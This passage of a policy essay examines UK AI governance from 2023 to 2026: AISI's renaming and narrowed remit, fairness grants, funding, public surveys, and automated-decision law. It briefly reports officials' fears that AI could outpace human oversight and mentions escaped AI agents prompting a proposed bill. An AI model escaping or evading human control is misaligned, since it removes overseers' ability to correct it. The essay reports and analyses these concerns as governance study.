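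The link between Ada and *Guardrails for growth* is harder to trace. The committee behind it questioned Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall in April 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Both had criticised the priorities of the Bletchley summit. MPs later cited that day's hearing for the idea that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI testing and assurance. They also recommended a new regulator, although Lawrence had strongly supported leaving AI to the existing ones in 2023. Appearing as a witness is therefore poor evidence of influence. Lawrence had been a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, but he was not necessarily speaking for it, and any part the institute played is harder to identify.

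ControlAI wrote the text of Sobel's bill, but the breaches themselves probably explain the November report better than any one organisation's lobbying. By then Ada, the human rights committee, Anthropic and, up to a point, OpenAI all wanted binding rules, despite having very different interests. Ada had made a detailed case for legal powers before the incidents that persuaded others.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

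On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to Burnham, and AISI published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They said companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

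They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is awkward for supporters of pre-market approval, because a regulator could not tell a developer which safeguards would be good enough. It is at least as awkward for supporters of the voluntary system, who rely on developers to fix what AISI finds, because somebody may have to tell a developer to stop if no adequate fix exists.

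Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He also disclosed that a cyberattack using AI tools had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its principles would include human control, openness about risks, prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

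Several of these principles overlap with the gaps in *Guardrails for growth*, but Burnham was trying to secure them first through international agreement. Byrne's committee had warned that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027. In the meantime, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

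The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. AISI had no power to order that delay or extend it.

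## Whether present harms lost their place in policy

The signatories of the 2023 open letter feared that ministers who concentrated on extreme risks would neglect the people AI was already harming. Sunak's government said it would deal with both problems. When it launched AISI that November, it promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. Officials also said AISI would make technical tools for regulators, and their only example was a way to check training data for bias.

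Fifteen months later, a new government took bias off the list.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release from the same day, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work on some of these with the Home Office.

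It is odd that officials mentioned freedom of speech, since the 2023 launch plan gave AISI no role in policing what people said. The closest topic in the plan was misinformation. Officials may have wanted to reassure people who suspected that a body studying misinformation would become a censor.

The government also maintained that the institute's work and priorities had not changed. Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change", and ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its team had "always" had (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). His department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

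That is roughly true of what AISI had done, since its staff had published a study of bias in career advice but had worked mostly on weapons, hacking and safeguards. It is much less true of what the government had said AISI would do. The 2023 commitment on bias may have been minor, but it was public, and critics could hold ministers to it until February 2025.

Kyle gave his reasons in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He said his department was already addressing bias and freedom of speech elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant programme on bias, and work on *AI assurance*. AI assurance means checking that AI systems work as they should and giving buyers and users evidence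 that they do.

### Three objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope, according to LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025). He said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for the harms they had promised to tackle through AISI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

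Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He thought security and transparency reinforced each other. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. This was a fair worry about the direction of policy, but AISI lost an ambition rather than a working check, because it usually could not inspect training data anyway.

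AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, focused on AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory rather than on bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. An enemy might extract sensitive data that the armed forces had used to train a model, or exploit weaknesses in the model itself. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating such dangers, but she feared that, in the name of security, it would examine military systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships, and Kyle had announced one with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name.

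### Crowding out and narrowing

In 2023 critics worried that extreme risks would crowd out present harms. That year *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. By 2025 Ada and AI Now worried that national security would narrow the meaning of safety. The two worries are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about which subjects will get less attention.

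Fraud, a present harm, moved up AISI's agenda in 2025 while bias slipped down, so extreme risks had not crowded out present harms as a group. The new criminal misuse team was there to study fraud, and ministers also announced that month that they would outlaw owning AI tools optimised for producing images of child sexual abuse. Extreme risks also stayed on the agenda. In his letter, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's international report on the possibility that danger might come "from the models themselves", without anyone misusing them.

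The harms that lost their place in policy in 2025 were those done by lawful organisations in their ordinary business, such as a recruiter whose software marks down women or a benefits office that wrongly flags a claimant. Unions and rights groups had cared most about these cases in 2023, so the change was a loss for the people they spoke for. The security agenda that displaced these harms also covered many present harms, but mainly those done by criminal gangs and hostile states.

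AISI narrowed its focus but kept some work on present harms. It still funded its grants on hospitals and workplaces, and it continued to study how chatbots affect people's opinions and feelings. The Alan Turing Institute was under similar pressure to shift towards security, so researchers who wanted to work on bias at a national institute had reason to worry about both.

### The programme that Kyle named

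The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a small programme, and it ended in March 2025, within five weeks of Kyle's letter. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had opened it on 16 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, with up to £400,000, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later put the total at just over £465,000. Four of the 75 bids won funding, according to the Open University (2024), one of the winners. DSIT published the findings in December 2025 in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). It called them a strong foundation for future work, but promised no further grants in the conclusion.

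The four teams did useful work with the money. Coefficient Systems, a company, tested nine language models on almost identical CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. It asked each model to rank the candidates for four jobs, 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, and the direction depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering post. An employer who checked only the human resources result might conclude that the model was biased in women's favour.

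Researchers at King's College London examined a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients, using more than 10,000 patient records. It did worse for patients with short records, who included younger people and emergency admissions. Women were also underrepresented in the training data, because hospitals had been worse at identifying cardiac arrest in women. The team changed the model's design and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians then agreed with it in about 90% of test cases. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that alerts tutors to students who may be struggling.

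The Turing won the fourth grant. Its researchers tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative, and found no significant difference in how it judged news about richer and poorer parts of the world. They also found that adding a very positive statement or some large numbers could change the model's answer. DSIT wrote that all four projects had detected some bias, which seems to overstate what this one found.

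Kyle could argue that the programme suited the problem better than AISI did. Its teams studied particular systems in a hospital, a university and a recruitment process, the approach Ada favoured. They also worked with the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, regulators with legal powers that AISI lacked.

But the CV experiment also shows that the government gave up a chance to test some models for such biases before release. The biases were in general-purpose language models, the type that AISI examines, and a recruitment tool that an employer buys may have the same biases if it is built on one. A small company with a grant can test a model once it is on sale, but AISI sees some models before release and can ask the developer to fix what it finds at the stage when a correction would help the most people.

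### Money

AISI received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate, AISI spends more in three days than the Fairness Innovation Challenge cost in total.

This comparison is unfair to the department because AISI has to pay for specialist staff and computing power, while the challenge only gave out grants. But the gap is still large when only grants are compared. On 5 March 2025, as the fairness programme was ending, the UK government opened AISI's Challenge Fund for security research with £5 million, more than ten times the total of the fairness grants. AISI's later £27 million for alignment research, some of it from companies, was nearly 60 times that total.

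The fairness grants are also only part of what the state spends on bias. DSIT works on AI assurance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission made AI a priority in its plan for 2022 to 2025, and the Information Commissioner's Office also treats it as one. Counting DSIT's assurance work and the share of the two regulators' budgets that goes on AI would shrink the gap.

Even a full account could show only what ministers preferred. Proving displacement would require evidence that money for AISI came out of work on present harms, or would have gone there if the taskforce had never existed. The timing of the fairness grants suggests that it did not happen. Officials launched them during the busiest weeks of preparation for Bletchley, and the programme ended up slightly larger than planned. It was tiny from the start, so little money could have been diverted from it to frontier AI.

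### Public attention

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

The researchers divided people at random into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The last group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing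 various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The researchers did not use every measure in every study.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

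In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did not reappear in the larger third study, so it may have been chance. But only the second study included British participants, and the published estimate combines their answers with those of the Americans. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about Britain than their total size suggests.

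Hoes described the findings to the University of Zurich more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her caution seems right, because participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, which is very different from following the news for two years.

The open letter was mainly about ministers, not newspaper readers, and the experiments cannot show what happens in a government department. A minister can worry about biased benefits software and still spend her only free afternoon at a summit on biological weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the Zurich results are evidence against the simple claim that individuals are distracted from present harms, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas,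 funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that also considers political attention, finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. It concludes that attention to immediate harms had not fallen, and in some cases had grown alongside talk of existential risk. The paper appeared in January, a month before Kyle removed bias from AISI's remit, so it could not consider the clearest British example of a present harm losing its official place. But that example fits the distraction argument poorly, because Kyle justified the change more by national security and crime than by extinction.

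### The law on automated decisions

Before 2025, British data protection law generally barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by computer alone. The main exceptions were decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that wanted software to reject job applicants with no human involved had to qualify for one of these exceptions.

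Sunak's government had tried to relax this rule in a data protection bill, which lapsed when he called the 2024 election. Labour then made a similar change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most such decisions by computer, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and provide a human review if asked.

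This gives people turned down by an algorithm a right to complain in place of a general ban. The right is useful only to those who know they have it and have time to use it.

The legal change is weak evidence that frontier AI displaced present harms, though it was a setback for the signatories of the open letter. Ministers had proposed the earlier bill before they set up the taskforce or announced the summit, so their wish for looser rules did not depend on fear of extinction. Frontier AI did not replace automated decisions on Parliament's agenda either. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the next technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" on AI and preferred to regulate particular areas. Labour's promised law on the most powerful models had not appeared by then. One of the few areas where ministers were considering a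 new legal framework that month was police use of biometrics, a present harm on which Ada had campaigned for years.

The government's pursuit of economic growth explains what happened to the law better than its focus on frontier AI does. Parker, an associate director at Ada, complained that Kendall's department was promoting *sandboxes*, controlled trials in which companies can test products while exempt from some rules. Kyle had presented even the renaming of AISI as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Ministers who believed that regulation slowed adoption had a reason to hold back from regulating both frontier models and the software used in hiring.

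Frontier safety could still displace present harms in policy. If ministers take up the AI Safety and Security Bill that Byrne's committee proposed, it will need parliamentary time, and a bill written in response to escaped AI agents might leave little room to strengthen people's rights against automated refusals.

### What the public expected

Kyle cited no survey when he claimed that the new AISI matched "public expectations". Ada and the Turing had been surveying people about AI since 2022, and their results support his claim much more strongly on crime than on bias.

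The first survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), questioned more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, just before ChatGPT became widely known. The second, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), questioned 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Both used random sampling, which is more reliable than asking whoever volunteers online. The second also oversampled people with low incomes or few digital skills, and Black and Asian people. Ada published it a month after Kyle's letter, but respondents had answered before he announced the change, so they were not reacting to it.

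Among respondents, 61% had come across false information online that might have been AI-generated, 58% had encountered financial fraud or scams, and 58% had seen deepfakes. At least a fifth were unsure whether AI was involved, so these figures are a poor measure of how much harm AI has done. But they suggest that many people would welcome a team working on criminal misuse.

People were also worried about bias and automated decisions. Shown a list of possible concerns about general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, 50% chose biased content and 47% chose harmful content. Overall, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affected their lives, as were 68% of those on lower incomes. The share concerned about using AI to assess who should get welfare benefits rose from 44% in the first survey to 59% in the second, though only 18% of people in the second survey had heard of this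 use.

People with more reason to fear an unfair decision were often more worried. Across the population, 39% were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. But when asked about the benefits of using AI to judge whether someone would repay a loan, 44% said it would be less likely than a person to discriminate.

The surveys also show strong support for legal powers. Respondents could choose several things that would make them more comfortable with AI. In the second survey, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% in the first, and 65% chose procedures for appealing against an AI's decision. The first survey left out Northern Ireland, as Modhvadia notes in *How do people feel about AI?*, but Northern Ireland's population is too small to explain a ten-point rise. The preference for laws held across political orientations,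 according to NatCen, the research organisation whose panel the second survey used. And 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the survey together, but their representatives drew rather different advice from it in Ada's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Octavia Field Reid of Ada used the results to attack ministers for failing to legislate. Helen Margetts of the Turing was gentler, saying the findings showed the importance of the government's own promise to fund regulators' expertise in AI.

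Ada polled the public again in late 2025, asking 1,928 UK adults only about regulation. Of these, 89% agreed that companies should hold back AI products until they had proved them safe, even if this slowed things down, and 82% supported compulsory safety testing. The poll also found that 84% were concerned that government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. The results came out a day after the technology minister had in effect dismissed an overarching AI bill, according to Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*.

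Ada was campaigning for much of what these respondents supported, and it is easier for people to agree that products should be safe when they haven't been told the downsides of delay. The word "proved" also sets a high standard, given the limits of model testing. The poll is good evidence that people wanted the state to be able to intervene, but weaker evidence of how much growth they would give up for it.

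Kyle could fairly reply that he was writing about "an organisation like the Institute", not about AI policy as a whole. The questions about bias, appeals and legal powers do not settle which public body should do the work. Someone who worries about biased software might still want an equality regulator to deal with it and leave AISI to study weapons. But the government had reason to know that people might expect fairness from AI policy. In 2022 its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation polled 4,120 adults and held focus groups on how government should govern AI. The subjects included fairness, transparency and accountability (CDEI, 2023).
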